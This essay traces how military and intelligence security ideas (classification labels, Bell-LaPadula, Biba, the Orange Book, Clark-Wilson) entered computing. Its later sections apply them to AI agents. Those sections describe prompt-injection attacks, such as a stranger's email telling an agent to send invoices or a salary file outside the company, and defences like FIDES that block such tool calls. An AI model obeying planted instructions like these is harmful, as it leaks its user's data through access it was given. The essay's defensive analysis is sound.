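# What cybersecurity borrowed from military and intelligence practice, and what of it works for AI agents

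## How military and intelligence ideas entered computer security

Much of the working language of computer security comes from armed forces and intelligence services. Security staff classify documents, set red teams to attack what blue teams defend, describe a break-in as a "kill chain" and buy "threat intelligence". Some of these borrowings are only vocabulary, but others are methods. Most of the early methods came from the United States defence establishment in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share expensive computers and the agencies that kept secrets on them became alarmed.

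Organisations now apply the same methods to AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to read mail, run code or change files, for example. Whether methods made for officers, clerks and spies suit AI agents depends on why those methods worked.

### Many users on one machine

Early computers ran jobs in batches. A user handed in a deck of punched cards, the operators ran one program after another, and the user came back hours later for the printout. Protecting secrets on such a machine mostly meant guarding the room. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) describes the traditional principle as isolating the whole system in a place that outsiders could hardly enter.

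A time-sharing computer gives each user's program a small slice of processor time in rotation, so quickly that each person seems to have the machine alone. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that by 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users over telephone lines. The economic case for time-sharing was strong because computers were expensive and programmers no longer had to wait hours to learn of a mistake. But different people's programs and data now sat together in main memory, and users worked out of sight of each other and of the operators.

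Universities did not much mind. Their designers had to stop one program from overwriting another, but stopping one user from reading another's files was not a pressing concern. At Edinburgh, where MacKenzie used a pioneering system, a four-letter password still guarded entry in the late 1980s, and nobody ever had to change it. For an agency that holds secrets, reading is the whole problem: a copied secret is a lost one, and the original stays where it was, so that nobody notices. The Department of Defense was in an awkward position here, because its own research agency, ARPA, had paid for much of the early work on time-sharing. The savings kept pulling in the same direction for years. The Air Force officer Roger Schell (2013), in an article first printed in 1979, was still warning that commanders, for the sake of efficiency, were giving people with little or no clearance easier access to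 classified machines. (A clearance is official permission to see information up to a given level of secrecy.)

### Atlantic City, 1967

A few people at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that worked closely with the Air Force, had been discussing computer security for years before it was first discussed in public. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (Misa, 2016) starts the story in 1958. *RAND and the Information Evolution* (Ware, 2008), a memoir by Willis Ware, an engineer in the RAND group, describes the lucky circumstance that made the subject public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, had built a time-sharing system with a full set of access controls, serving terminals at its headquarters and around the world. Ware knew about the system. The NSA was so secretive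 that people in the industry joked its initials stood for "No Such Agency", but it let one of its employees, Bernard Peters, speak publicly about such matters under its name. Ware, Peters and two other RAND researchers offered the Spring Joint Computer Conference a ready-made session, and the organisers accepted it.

In his opening talk, printed in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), Ware examined each part of a shared computer for ways it could leak information. The circuits radiate signals that an eavesdropper might pick up. A switching centre can connect a line to the wrong user. A maintenance engineer tracing a fault may learn how the protections work and rewire the machine to get round them. Somebody could attach a recorder to a terminal or read the printer ribbon. A skilled user might change the software to leave a hidden way in.

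Peters was stricter, arguing that a system's designers must treat every program, and by extension every user, as hostile. The memory protection then on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area but not from reading there, and classified work needed protection against both. Peters also wanted an identifiable authority to approve the operating system, the software that shares the machine among its users. In the armed services that would be a security officer and in business the management, but Peters questioned whether anyone could tell who was in charge in a university. Peters estimated that doing all this properly would add about ten per cent to the cost, a figure that later proved too low.

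### The contractor in St. Louis

In the same year a defence contractor in St. Louis was using a large IBM computer for classified work on a fighter aircraft. Because the machine was expensive, the contractor asked the Department of Defense for permission to run unclassified jobs on it at the same time. It hoped to sell the time to local businesses, which would connect from their own premises. The department discovered that it had no policy on this. The Defense Science Board's account also mentions the growing number of shared systems that government offices were buying, and a position paper, passed up through the bureaucracy, in which a group of research security administrators asked for action. The question reached ARPA in June 1967, and by October there was a task force, chaired by Ware.

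The task force also spread ideas through its members, who came from the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, Lockheed, IBM, MIT and the Chemical Abstracts Service, a publisher of chemistry indexes. Its report, which became known as the Ware report, appeared in February 1970. Among other things, it proposed extending the government's system for classifying paper documents to users, terminals and files.

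The task force's report went to defense agencies and their contractors, but generally not to civil agencies or the rest of industry. The sponsors marked it Confidential because officials had taken part and readers might have mistaken its proposals for coming policy, not because it contained great secrets. ARPA's successor declassified the text in October 1975, and RAND reissued it for general readers in October 1979. By then, according to the new foreword, ideas and even figures from the report had found their way into the technical literature. So for most of a decade, the fullest treatment of the problem circulated among people who already shared the military's assumptions, while others learned its conclusions second-hand, often without the reasoning.

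Ware told the interviewer David Walden, in *Willis H. Ware*, that the report laid the foundation for the later Air Force and ARPA research. But Schell, who ran some of that research, thought the panel had described the problems and offered almost no solutions.

### How the ideas travelled

Military and intelligence ideas entered computer security mainly through funding. Government contracts produced nearly all of the important early papers, according to UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, a collection the university assembled because the originals had become so hard to find. Researchers wrote the papers as reports for a sponsor and passed them to colleagues, and they seldom reached the general computing community. In 1972 Schell, then a major in the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, commissioned a study from the consultant James Anderson. Its panel concluded that no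 existing system could safely hold information that some of its users had no clearance to see, that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and that $8 million of research might fix the problem. Few people were involved in this work, and some served on more than one study. Anderson and two other panel members had also sat on Ware's task force. The title page of James P. Anderson & Co. (1972) lists people from the NSA, from the contractors TRW and System Development Corporation, and from MITRE, a non-profit that did engineering for the Air Force. The Air Force then paid for the mathematical models of security that later sections describe, until the funding stopped abruptly in 1976. The NSA also paid for research, but the scientists who took its grants could not say openly where the money came from.

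The US government meant procurement rules to produce the secure systems that research grants had not. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces its shift from funding research and special systems to evaluating commercial products. The Orange Book, which the Department of Defense issued in its definitive form in 1985, defined a series of security grades. Manufacturers would include secure systems in their normal product range, the government would grade them, and a purchasing officer with no technical knowledge could write the required grade into a contract. But purchasing officers did not enforce the requirements. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote industry people who saw tenders demand strong security and then waive it, and the first system to earn the top grade, from Honeywell, sold fewer than thirty copies.

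Contractors carried ideas from one customer to the next, mostly through what their staff knew. Steven Lipner, for example, sat on Anderson's panel for MITRE in 1972 and later worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, which spent most of the 1980s on a highly secure operating system of the kind the panel had called for. Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled it after deciding that too few customers would buy it.

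In the early 1960s the Air Force had no career path for officers who understood computers. It might put them in charge of a minor machine at a remote base, or of an office with no computer at all. Ware recalls that the younger officers quickly saw they would need a civilian job to have a career in computing. Schell stayed in the Air Force, rose to colonel, became deputy director of the NSA's computer security centre and, after retiring, led commercial security companies.

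Earlier in his career, Schell applied a military hardware practice to software, as he told the historian Jeffrey Yost in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell* (2012). In the mid-1960s, the contractor for the Air Force's air-defence software kept no fixed versions of its programs. When Schell returned after a couple of months with the same test data, it would not run on the new version or on the old version that had supposedly passed. Admiral Rickover's submarine programme had already introduced strict configuration management for hardware, which means keeping one agreed version of a thing and recording every change to it. Schell applied the rule to software by locking the program decks in safes to which only he had the combination. The Air Defense Command's representative at the contractor's plant, an officer who far outranked Schell, objected that a third of the programmers would quit and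 the nation would be at risk. Schell, then a lieutenant, had his own superior's backing, without which the safes would probably not have lasted. By Schell's account, the practice became a military standard that civilian engineers later adopted.

### A word, a model or a habit

When people say that computer security "borrowed" something from the military, they may mean a word, a formal model or an operational habit. A company that stamps "Secret" on its price list and changes nothing else has borrowed a word. If its file server compares the stamp with each reader's permission and refuses to open the file for anyone whose permission is too low, the company has borrowed a formal model, a rule exact enough for a machine to apply and for a mathematician to reason about. If an employee who finds the list in a corridor returns it to its owner at once and reports the lapse, the company has acquired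 an operational habit, something that people or systems do repeatedly and that can be described without military words.

A company can have any one of these without the others. The word is the easiest to adopt and the most likely to bring along a metaphor, such as a castle or a battlefield, and its assumptions. The habit is usually the most useful, and it depends most on its surroundings.

Five borrowings account for most of the traffic. Each has a convenient date, though the practice was often older than its public appearance.

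- **Classification rules**, which settle who may read what by comparing labels, entered computing with the Ware report in 1970.
- **Break-in tests** by an authorised group, which the 1970s called a tiger team, have their landmark in Anderson's report of 1972.
- **Layered defence**, or defence in depth, places several different safeguards so that one can fail without the whole failing. By 2000 the NSA was arranging its published guidance around the phrase.
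- **The kill chain**, an attack described as a sequence of steps that must each succeed, dates from 2011 in this field, when three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin adapted a military targeting sequence to network intrusions.
- **Threat intelligence** is analysed information about who attacks, how and why. It reached a wide public in 2013, when the security company Mandiant tied years of break-ins at private firms to a unit of the Chinese army.

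### The test of a borrowing

Ware had doubts about applying military security ideas to other computer systems before the practice had properly begun. In a 1967 paper, Ware used "security" for the protection of classified defence information and "privacy" for the protection of sensitive information anywhere else. Both needed the same hardware and nearly the same software, but their users differed. Users of a classified system are trained, answer to one authority, and face legal punishment if they misbehave, so a designer can rely on their good conduct as part of the system. They are expected to return a classified document they find in a hallway and to report it when their terminal displays the wrong file. Ware saw no such common discipline on a network shared by many companies, and warned that a design that protects classified information would not automatically protect other kinds equally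 well.

That warning contains the test that the following sections apply to each practice, which is whether the condition that made it work in its original setting also holds in the new one. The Orange Book shows what happens when that test is skipped. Its upper grades met the needs of an organisation with several levels of clearance, a powerful foreign adversary and an overriding fear of disclosure. MacKenzie and Pottinger explain that banks cared more about preventing tampering with their records than about keeping them secret. Neither banks nor civil agencies had an elaborate system of clearances, and civil government and industry did not believe that they faced the same threat. They wanted the modest functions of the lower grades. Ware later moved some way towards the opposite view, concluding in *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987) that defence and commerce would need uniform and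 standardised safeguards. Judging by sales, the 1967 warning was the better forecast.

AI agents are an even more unusual setting for these practices. An agent works with access that somebody has given it, as an employee does, and can repeat an action thousands of times, as a program can. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in material that an AI model reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Neither employees nor ordinary programs have this weakness in quite the same form. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message, from a stranger, tells the reader to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives both the manager's request and the stranger's message as text, and it may act on either. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it sends the invoices using the access the manager gave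 it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password.

The clerk who returns the document in Ware's hallway has been trained, risks losing a job or worse, and can tell a superior's order from a note lying on the floor. Developers can train an agent to ignore the note, with imperfect results, but they cannot threaten it with prison, and prompt injection attacks its ability to tell the order from the note. A practice that relies on the clerk's judgement is therefore less suited to an agent. A log of every file opened does not depend on that judgement, so it will work as well for an agent, provided that the agent cannot edit the log.

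## Classification levels turned into rules a computer can enforce

Governments classify documents by how much harm their disclosure would do. The American scale runs from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and a reader's clearance must be at least as high as the document's level. A document may also belong to a compartment, a named subject area, such as nuclear weapons, for which a person needs separate admission. A general with a Top Secret clearance may therefore have no right to read a Secret paper on warhead design. Under the rule of need-to-know, a reader with the right clearance and compartment must also have a task that requires the information.

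People apply these rules with judgement. A registry clerk checks who is asking, and an officer who has read a Top Secret cable knows not to copy a paragraph of it into an ordinary letter. A shared computer has no clerk, and a program can copy a paragraph anywhere it has permission to write, so somebody had to state the rules exactly enough for a machine to apply them.

### The Ware report's flags

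The Ware task force proposed that the computer keep a catalogue of flags showing the security status of every user, terminal, file and job (a piece of work that a user gives the machine). The appendix to the Defense Science Board's report specifies the scheme formally, with procedures for defining levels and compartments, updating clearances, registering terminals and processing each request for a file. MacKenzie and Pottinger summarise the scheme's central rule as "no read up". A user with a Secret clearance, at a suitable terminal, could run a job that read Secret, Confidential and Unclassified files, but not Top Secret ones. Compartments could further restrict which files the job could read.

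That much carried over easily from paper. But a computer also produces new information from old, and the task force noted that a figure for a weapon's range might be more sensitive than the data used to calculate it. The system might therefore have to change a job's flag while the job ran. Nobody put the task force's model into practice. In 1972, Anderson's panel criticised it for listing conditions that a secure system had to meet without showing that they were sufficient.

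### ADEPT-50 and the high-water mark

By then the System Development Corporation, a RAND offshoot, had built a working time-sharing system called ADEPT-50, with partial funding from ARPA. It ran on a standard IBM computer, the System/360 model 50. ADEPT-50 kept a profile for each user, terminal, job and file, with a level, a set of compartments and a list of people with a need to know, as Weissman explained in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969).

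At login the system gave the job the lower of the user's and the terminal's clearance levels, and only the compartments that both had. A user with a Top Secret clearance and several compartments, sitting at a Secret terminal registered for one unrelated compartment, got a job with a Secret clearance and no compartments. The job could open a file if its level was at least as high as the file's, its compartments included all of the file's, and the user was on the file's list.

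What label should a new file get? Operations staff feared that automatic labelling would produce too many over-classified files, while security officers feared too many under-classified ones. Weissman's answer was that most new files come from existing ones, so a new file should take the combined label of everything the job had opened. If L(n) is the recorded level after the job has opened n files, and K(n) the recorded set of compartments, then:

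- L(n) = max(L(n − 1), level of the nth file)
- K(n) = K(n − 1) ∪ compartments of the nth file

L(0) is the lowest level and K(0) is empty. Weissman called the result the high-water mark, after the ring that bathwater leaves on a tub.

Neither formula can give a smaller result than the step before. Suppose an analyst opens an Unclassified telephone list, then a Secret report from a nuclear compartment, and types a lunch menu into a new file. The system labels the menu Secret and nuclear. Opening more Unclassified files will not lower the mark, and any later job that reads the menu picks up its label and passes it to the files it creates. The labels in such a system rise over months until a person with authority lowers them by hand. Weissman admitted that the scheme tended to over-classify files created late in a job.

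It could also leave data with too low a label, because only new files took the mark. An existing file kept its label, and the published rules compared that label with the job's clearance, not with what the job had already read. Under those rules, a program could read a Secret file and write its contents into an existing Unclassified one.

The controls took only about five per cent of the development effort and one or two per cent of processor time. Weissman had hoped to confine the critical code to one part of the system, but it ended up scattered throughout, which made it harder to check and lowered confidence in it. An Air Force review in 1969 found the risks too great.

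### Bell and LaPadula's two rules

Anderson's panel wanted to start from a small, separate piece of software. Its report described a reference monitor, which checks every access against the rules, protects itself from tampering and is simple enough for people to analyse completely. Schell called the software that does this the security kernel. An early demonstration kernel from MITRE had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. To check that a kernel was correct, its designers needed an exact definition of "secure". Between 1972 and 1976, the Air Force paid David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE to supply one.

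The model has subjects, which are users and the programs running on their behalf, and objects, such as files. Each has a label (l, C), where l is a level and C is a set of compartments. Label (l₁, C₁) *dominates* label (l₂, C₂) when its level is at least as high (l₁ ≥ l₂) and it includes every compartment of the other (C₁ ⊇ C₂). Some labels can't be compared. For example, if one Secret label is for nuclear information and another is for codes, neither dominates the other.

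- **No read up**, the "simple security property": a program may read an object only if the program's label dominates the object's.
- **No write down**, the "\*-property" (pronounced "star property"): a program may write to an object only if the object's label dominates the program's.

Together, the two rules guarantee that anything a program can alter has a label at least as high as anything it can read. People can also use an ordinary table of permissions to share a document, but only with others whom the two rules already allow to see it.

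A system with two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two compartments, N for nuclear and C for codes, has eight possible labels. An analyst's programs run at (Top Secret, {N}) and can do the following.

| File | Label | Read? | Write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike plan | (Top Secret, {N}) | yes | yes |
| Reactor inspection rota | (Secret, {N}) | yes | no |
| Cipher manual | (Secret, {C}) | no | no |
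| Shared notes | (Secret, {}) | yes | no |
| Joint archive | (Top Secret, {N, C}) | no | yes |

Now suppose that a spy with the clearance (Secret, {}) offers colleagues a program that formats tables but also copies whatever it is working on into the shared notes. Daniel Edwards, the NSA's representative on Anderson's panel, introduced the name Trojan horse for such a program. When the analyst runs it on the strike plan, it acts for the analyst, so it runs at (Top Secret, {N}) and may read the plan. If "no read up" were the only rule, the program could write the plan into the shared notes, where the spy could read it. The \*-property blocks that write because the notes are at (Secret, {}), which is too low and lacks the compartment N. This works even if nobody has inspected the program or suspects it. The program can still copy the plan into the joint archive, but the spy cannot read the archive.

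The paper system relied on the officer not to copy the cable into a letter. The \*-property replaces that reliance with a check, which is why some designers of AI agents have gone back to it. The check is inconvenient. The analyst cannot correct a date in the inspection rota without starting a new session at a lower label. A harmless summary written in the Top Secret session stays Top Secret until someone authorised downgrades it, so information moves to higher classification levels, as it did in ADEPT-50.

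Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change preserves the two rules and the table of permissions, every later state is secure. They called this the Basic Security Theorem, and it lets a designer check each operation once instead of every possible sequence of operations. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel that followed such a model exactly was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of.

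In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory answered with an imaginary System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every label in the system to the lowest level. Everyone may then read everything, yet every state still satisfies the rules because all the labels are equal. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model. At the least, the two rules need a third governing who may change a label and when.

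### Biba's reversal

The Bell–LaPadula rules do not stop a program from corrupting a file. In the example, any Secret program with the right compartment can write rubbish into the Top Secret strike plan. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to address this. In his version, labels stand for integrity, meaning how far people can rely on the data. A program may read an object only if the object's label dominates its own, and may write to an object only if its own label dominates the object's. The payroll program, which has a high label, therefore cannot read a file of doubtful origin, nor can a program with a low label change the payroll.

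Biba's rules let information move from higher integrity levels to lower ones, but never the other way. If a system enforces both these rules and the secrecy rules, and gives each item the same label for secrecy and integrity, programs can exchange data only with programs that have the same label. The usual remedy is to keep two separate labels, but then somebody has to assign and maintain both. Van Vleck writes in *B2 Security Evaluation*, a collection of participants' memories, that Digital Equipment Corporation built Biba's model into its secure operating system, but nobody used it.

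### Trusted programs and covert channels

Engineers who tried to apply the Bell–LaPadula rules to real systems soon had to make exceptions. The program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret text, so it must run at Top Secret. But then the \*-property forbids it to write to the queues for Secret and Unclassified printing. Unless designers gave every level its own path to the printer, they had to exempt the program and trust it never to mix the levels. Backup programs and network interfaces needed similar exemptions. Someone then had to prove each of these "trusted subjects" harmless, even though they were outside the small kernel that was supposed to make proof possible.

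The Naval Research Laboratory tried the rules in an experiment with military electronic mail, where people constantly handle messages of different levels. Lipner reports that the system was almost unusable and hard to use securely. People needed exemptions from the rules to get their work done, but with those exemptions the mathematical guarantee no longer covered the whole system. The rules apparently suited one Pentagon computer centre, where programmers with Secret clearances wrote models for analysts to run on Top Secret data, because the work moved in only one direction.

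The other difficulty was covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the model does not count as reading or writing. In an example from MacKenzie and Pottinger, a Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both read the same Unclassified file. The Top Secret program may not write to the file, but most systems lock a file against changes while anyone is reading it. The Top Secret program can therefore open the file to signal a one and leave it closed to signal a zero. The uncleared program tries to write to the file at regular intervals and notes whether the system refuses. This is a storage channel, because the lock briefly stores the message. In a timing channel, the Top Secret program might keep the processor busy until a chosen moment, and the uncleared program would read the signal from the clock.

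Such channels are usually slow and noisy, but every shared resource can provide one. A theoretical analysis in 1976 showed that no general procedure can certify an arbitrary protection system as free of leaks. Designers could only reduce how much data the channels could carry, often in ways that made the system worse for honest users. During the evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had designed and Honeywell sold, one developer wrote a tool that sent data from Top Secret down to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, according to Van Vleck, enough for a page of text in two or three minutes. A colleague then wrote a program that slowed all of Multics whenever it detected such signalling.

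Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, at the research institute SRI, proposed a broader definition of security, called "noninterference", that included these leaks. Nothing one group of users does may affect what another group can see. It is neater than Bell and LaPadula's definition, but critics found that it worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

### The Orange Book's grades

The Orange Book, first published by the Department of Defense's computer security centre in August 1983, turned this theory into grades for commercial products. The lowest grade, D, was for products that offered little or no protection. Each higher grade up to B3 required more security functions and stronger evidence that they worked. A1, the highest grade, required the same functions as B3 but stronger evidence. The counts below come from Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998. They include repeat evaluations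 of new versions, as well as a few databases and network components.

| Grade | Main demands | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also an audit log, and no leftovers from deleted files in new ones | 32 |
| B1 | Labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Also a documented formal security model and a search for covert storage channels | 6 |
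| B3 | Also a simpler core and a convincing argument that its specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Also a formal proof, made with approved software tools, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The centre expected manufacturers to get their existing products through C2 quickly and then move up to the higher levels. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". They assumed customers everywhere would want labels once products with them were on sale.

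Even an A1 proof covered only the design. In the early 1980s a trained specialist could prove perhaps two to six lines of program code a day, and fewer than 200 people could do the work. The mathematicians Robert Boyer and J Moore called proving only the design a travesty, since nobody had shown that the running program matched it. Peter Neumann of SRI defended the compromise, arguing that manufacturers would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone finished a complete proof, and that looking for mistakes in the design produced results soonest.

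Evaluation was slow and often quarrelsome. The centre had used IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files, as an example of a likely C2 product, but rated it only C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's failure to clear old data from reused storage. The Orange Book was written by people who had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators who applied it did not always read it the same way. In an online forum that reached more than 2,500 entries, evaluators and manufacturers argued over questions such as whether a channel between two programs was a "named object" and therefore subject to access control. The evaluators made the final decision, and they wanted design documents even for C2 and B1 products. Manufacturers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

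The Multics evaluation shows what a serious examination involved. It began in December 1982 and led to a B2 rating only in September 1985, even though the Orange Book's B2 requirements were written with Multics in mind. Air Force testers had broken into an earlier version in the 1970s. This time the evaluators listed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. Most were harmless, but five would have let an ordinary logged-in user take over the system. Olin Sibert, a consultant on the team who knew Multics well, had been confident they would find nothing serious. All five were programming mistakes that were easy to fix, but Sibert estimates the search took one to two person-years. The manufacturer cancelled Multics in June 1986, the month of the final report.

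Earl Boebert, who ran Honeywell's office for special Multics projects, thought the scheme had a fundamental flaw, which participants called "criteria creep". Evaluators read the same words more strictly as the threat grew, so a company that applied in 1983 had to meet a stricter standard for the same grade than one that applied in 1981. The centre never settled whether to freeze its interpretations and accept obsolete products, or make the early companies go through the process again. Delays were worse at the top of the scale. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, spent five years in detailed evaluation before it received its A1 grade in 1991.

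### "C2 by '92"

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher, Multics and Honeywell's poorly selling SCOMP. The government had by then settled for a lower grade. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The campaign worked in its own terms. Companies had completed 20 evaluations across all grades by the end of 1990, and another 56 in the following eight years, 17 of them in 1994 alone. Since most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, a government buyer could hardly avoid buying a C2 system.

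The value of the grade is less clear. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines that had no network connection and had their floppy drives disabled. Logging in, file permissions and audit logs became normal features of commercial systems, but Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. He judges that the scheme did more harm than good overall. Lipner had worked for a manufacturer that lost money on the scheme, but the sales figures support his verdict for the upper grades.

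The centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own schemes, and manufacturers had to pay for two evaluations. An international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. Around the same time, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This was the most damaging discovery, because the grades were meant to show how secure a product was. Evaluators had spent much of their effort checking documents and required features, while attackers looked for programming mistakes like the five in Multics. In 2014 the centre's American successor announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost, and it kept only narrow tests of specific features.

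### Clark and Wilson's objection

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney criticised the scheme's priorities. They argued that the defence establishment had made computer security a matter of keeping secrets, while businesses mostly need their records to be correct. They added that accountants already had methods for ensuring this, which did not resemble classification.

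A well-formed transaction restricts how data can be changed. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk enters each payment in two accounts that must balance, and the system records either both entries or neither. Separation of duty splits a sensitive action so that no single person can complete it. In a purchasing department, one employee requests the goods, another places the order, a third confirms delivery and a fourth authorises payment, so a thief would need accomplices.

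Clark and Wilson turned these practices into nine rules, which Katzke and Ruthberg reprint in summary. The computer must enforce four of them: it lets users change trusted data only through approved programs, allows each user only the programs and data on an authorised list, checks every user's identity, and lets only a security officer alter the lists. People must certify the other five: the trusted data agrees with the real world, each program leaves valid data valid, the lists separate duties properly, every program writes to a log that nobody can alter, and programs check or reject untrusted input.

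In the Bell–LaPadula model, an access decision depends on a subject and an object, while in the Clark–Wilson model it depends on the combination of user, program and data. For example, a clerk may change a stock figure only through the program that records deliveries.

AAS, a large business system, predated the model and followed all its rules, according to William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's. Auditors had complained that some AAS users held powers that should not be combined. The developers replied that the managers who had granted those powers were responsible. But there were by then too many types of transaction for any manager to know every dangerous combination, so the developers built a table of conflicts into the system. At first the system only advised managers of conflicts. When later audits still found too many exceptions, it began to block the conflicting combinations, and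 only central security administrators could override it. Unlike the Orange Book's upper grades, which were developed from theory before they had customers, these accounting controls were in use before the theory was written.

### The reply from the military side

A few months later, in October 1987, about forty specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to test Clark and Wilson's rules. Theodore Lee of the consultancy Trusted Information Systems, who had helped to write the Orange Book, argued in a paper written shortly afterwards that two natural extensions of military-style labels could express this commercial policy. The first was to use Biba's integrity labels, with a category for each role and each type of protected data. The second was the partly trusted program, which has one label for the minimum integrity of the data it may read and another for the maximum integrity of the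 data it may write. A payments program could then accept only entries in the clerks' category and produce only entries in the ledger's category.

Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summed up the workshop, found "general compatibility rather than antagonism". They also thought Clark and Wilson's rules were incomplete and not fully consistent. In favour of the military approach, they pointed out that the rules in the accounting program are worthless if a user can bypass it and edit the files or the log directly. That is still true, so Clark and Wilson's system needs a protected core of the kind Anderson's panel had described.

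Three years later Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), found a case that Lee's labels could not handle. In their example clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Labels work well if each role keeps to its own task, but in a real office a purchasing officer with time to spare helps to enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor verifies a complicated one. The essential rule is that nobody may handle the same invoice twice. Under Lee's scheme an officer with permission both to enter and to verify invoices could do both to the same one, and this could be prevented only by stopping officers from entering invoices at all.

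Nash and Poland's own solution was to attach to each invoice a list of the steps it must go through, with a space for the name of the person who performs each one. Before allowing a step, the system checks that the user may perform that type of step and that the user's name is not already entered for another. During lunch breaks, the only authorised person in the office may already have handled the invoice. Nash and Poland warned that staff would borrow each other's passwords if the system made no provision for this. Their system therefore lets a different qualified employee repeat the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, much like crossing out a signature and signing again.

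Clark and Wilson were right on the central question, though they partly caused the confusion by describing separation of duty as if it always meant fixed roles. A military label records how sensitive or reliable a piece of information is, but not who has already worked on it, and separation of duty often depends on that history. A system can add this record to its labels, as Nash and Poland did, but it then uses the record to enforce separation of duty, and comparing levels contributes nothing. Lee was right about the narrower point that fixed roles fit into labels, and the protected core serves both purposes.

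Real offices did not follow Clark and Wilson exactly either. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device for authenticating payment instructions. Financial institutions had several thousand in use. Two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, had to approve each instruction before the device would produce the code that made it valid. The clerk who typed in the details never logged in, which broke one of Clark and Wilson's rules and disqualified the device from even the Orange Book's C1 grade. Auditors still accepted it, because the officers checked the clerk's work and were individually accountable for it.

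## Secrecy and trust labels on the data an AI agent reads

Bell and LaPadula's no-write-down rule protects an analyst against a program that secretly works for a spy. An AI agent that obeys a prompt injection is much like that program, since it has its user's access and follows a stranger's instructions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups brought back the label rules to deal with prompt injection.

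### Why the check sits outside the model

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value. A language model has no separate input for such text. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as a single run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as explaining that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

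Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting delimiters around outside text, or by training the model to give real instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like one. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such methods as adding this distinction to a technology that does not inherently make it. They work poorly against determined attackers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers beat a combination of two trained defences every time, and twelve other defences with similar ease. A filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks is not much better, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

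*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program. The model may request any action, and separate software with fixed rules decides whether to carry it out. This is the reference monitor of Anderson's 1972 panel, with a language model in place of the untrusted program.

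### How FIDES checks a tool call

The clearest example is FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES gives every item of data two labels. The secrecy label lists the people who may read the item. The trust label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written the item, and "trusted" otherwise. For an email, the software can take the list of readers from the sender's and recipients' addresses.

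The agent's context, meaning everything currently in the model's input, also has a label that combines the labels of all its items. If the items have reader lists R₁, R₂, … Rₙ, the context's list is R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ, so only people on every list may read the context. The context counts as trusted only if every item in it is trusted.

Before each tool call, FIDES compares these labels with the policy for that tool. There are two basic rules:

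- **Trusted action:** the agent may do something consequential, such as making a payment, only if its context is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are all on the data's list of readers.

The second rule is a version of Bell and LaPadula's, and the first is a version of Biba's.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to handle their email. A message from a supplier contains an instruction to send the company's salary file to an outside address. The model starts to follow the instruction and opens the file.

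| What the agent reads | Item's trust | Item's readers | Context's trust | Context's readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | trusted | anyone | trusted | anyone |
| Supplier's email | untrusted | manager, supplier | untrusted | manager, supplier |
| Salary file | trusted | manager, payroll staff | untrusted | manager |

The model now issues a tool call to email the file to the outside address. The call fails the first rule because the context is untrusted, and the second because the address does not belong to the manager, who is the only permitted reader left. FIDES blocks the call without having to detect that the attacker's email is an attack, so rewording that email does not help the attacker.

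The first rule would also stop an honest reply to the supplier, because once the agent has read any outside text, the rule bars it from taking any consequential action for the rest of the session.

### Keeping outside text away from the planning model

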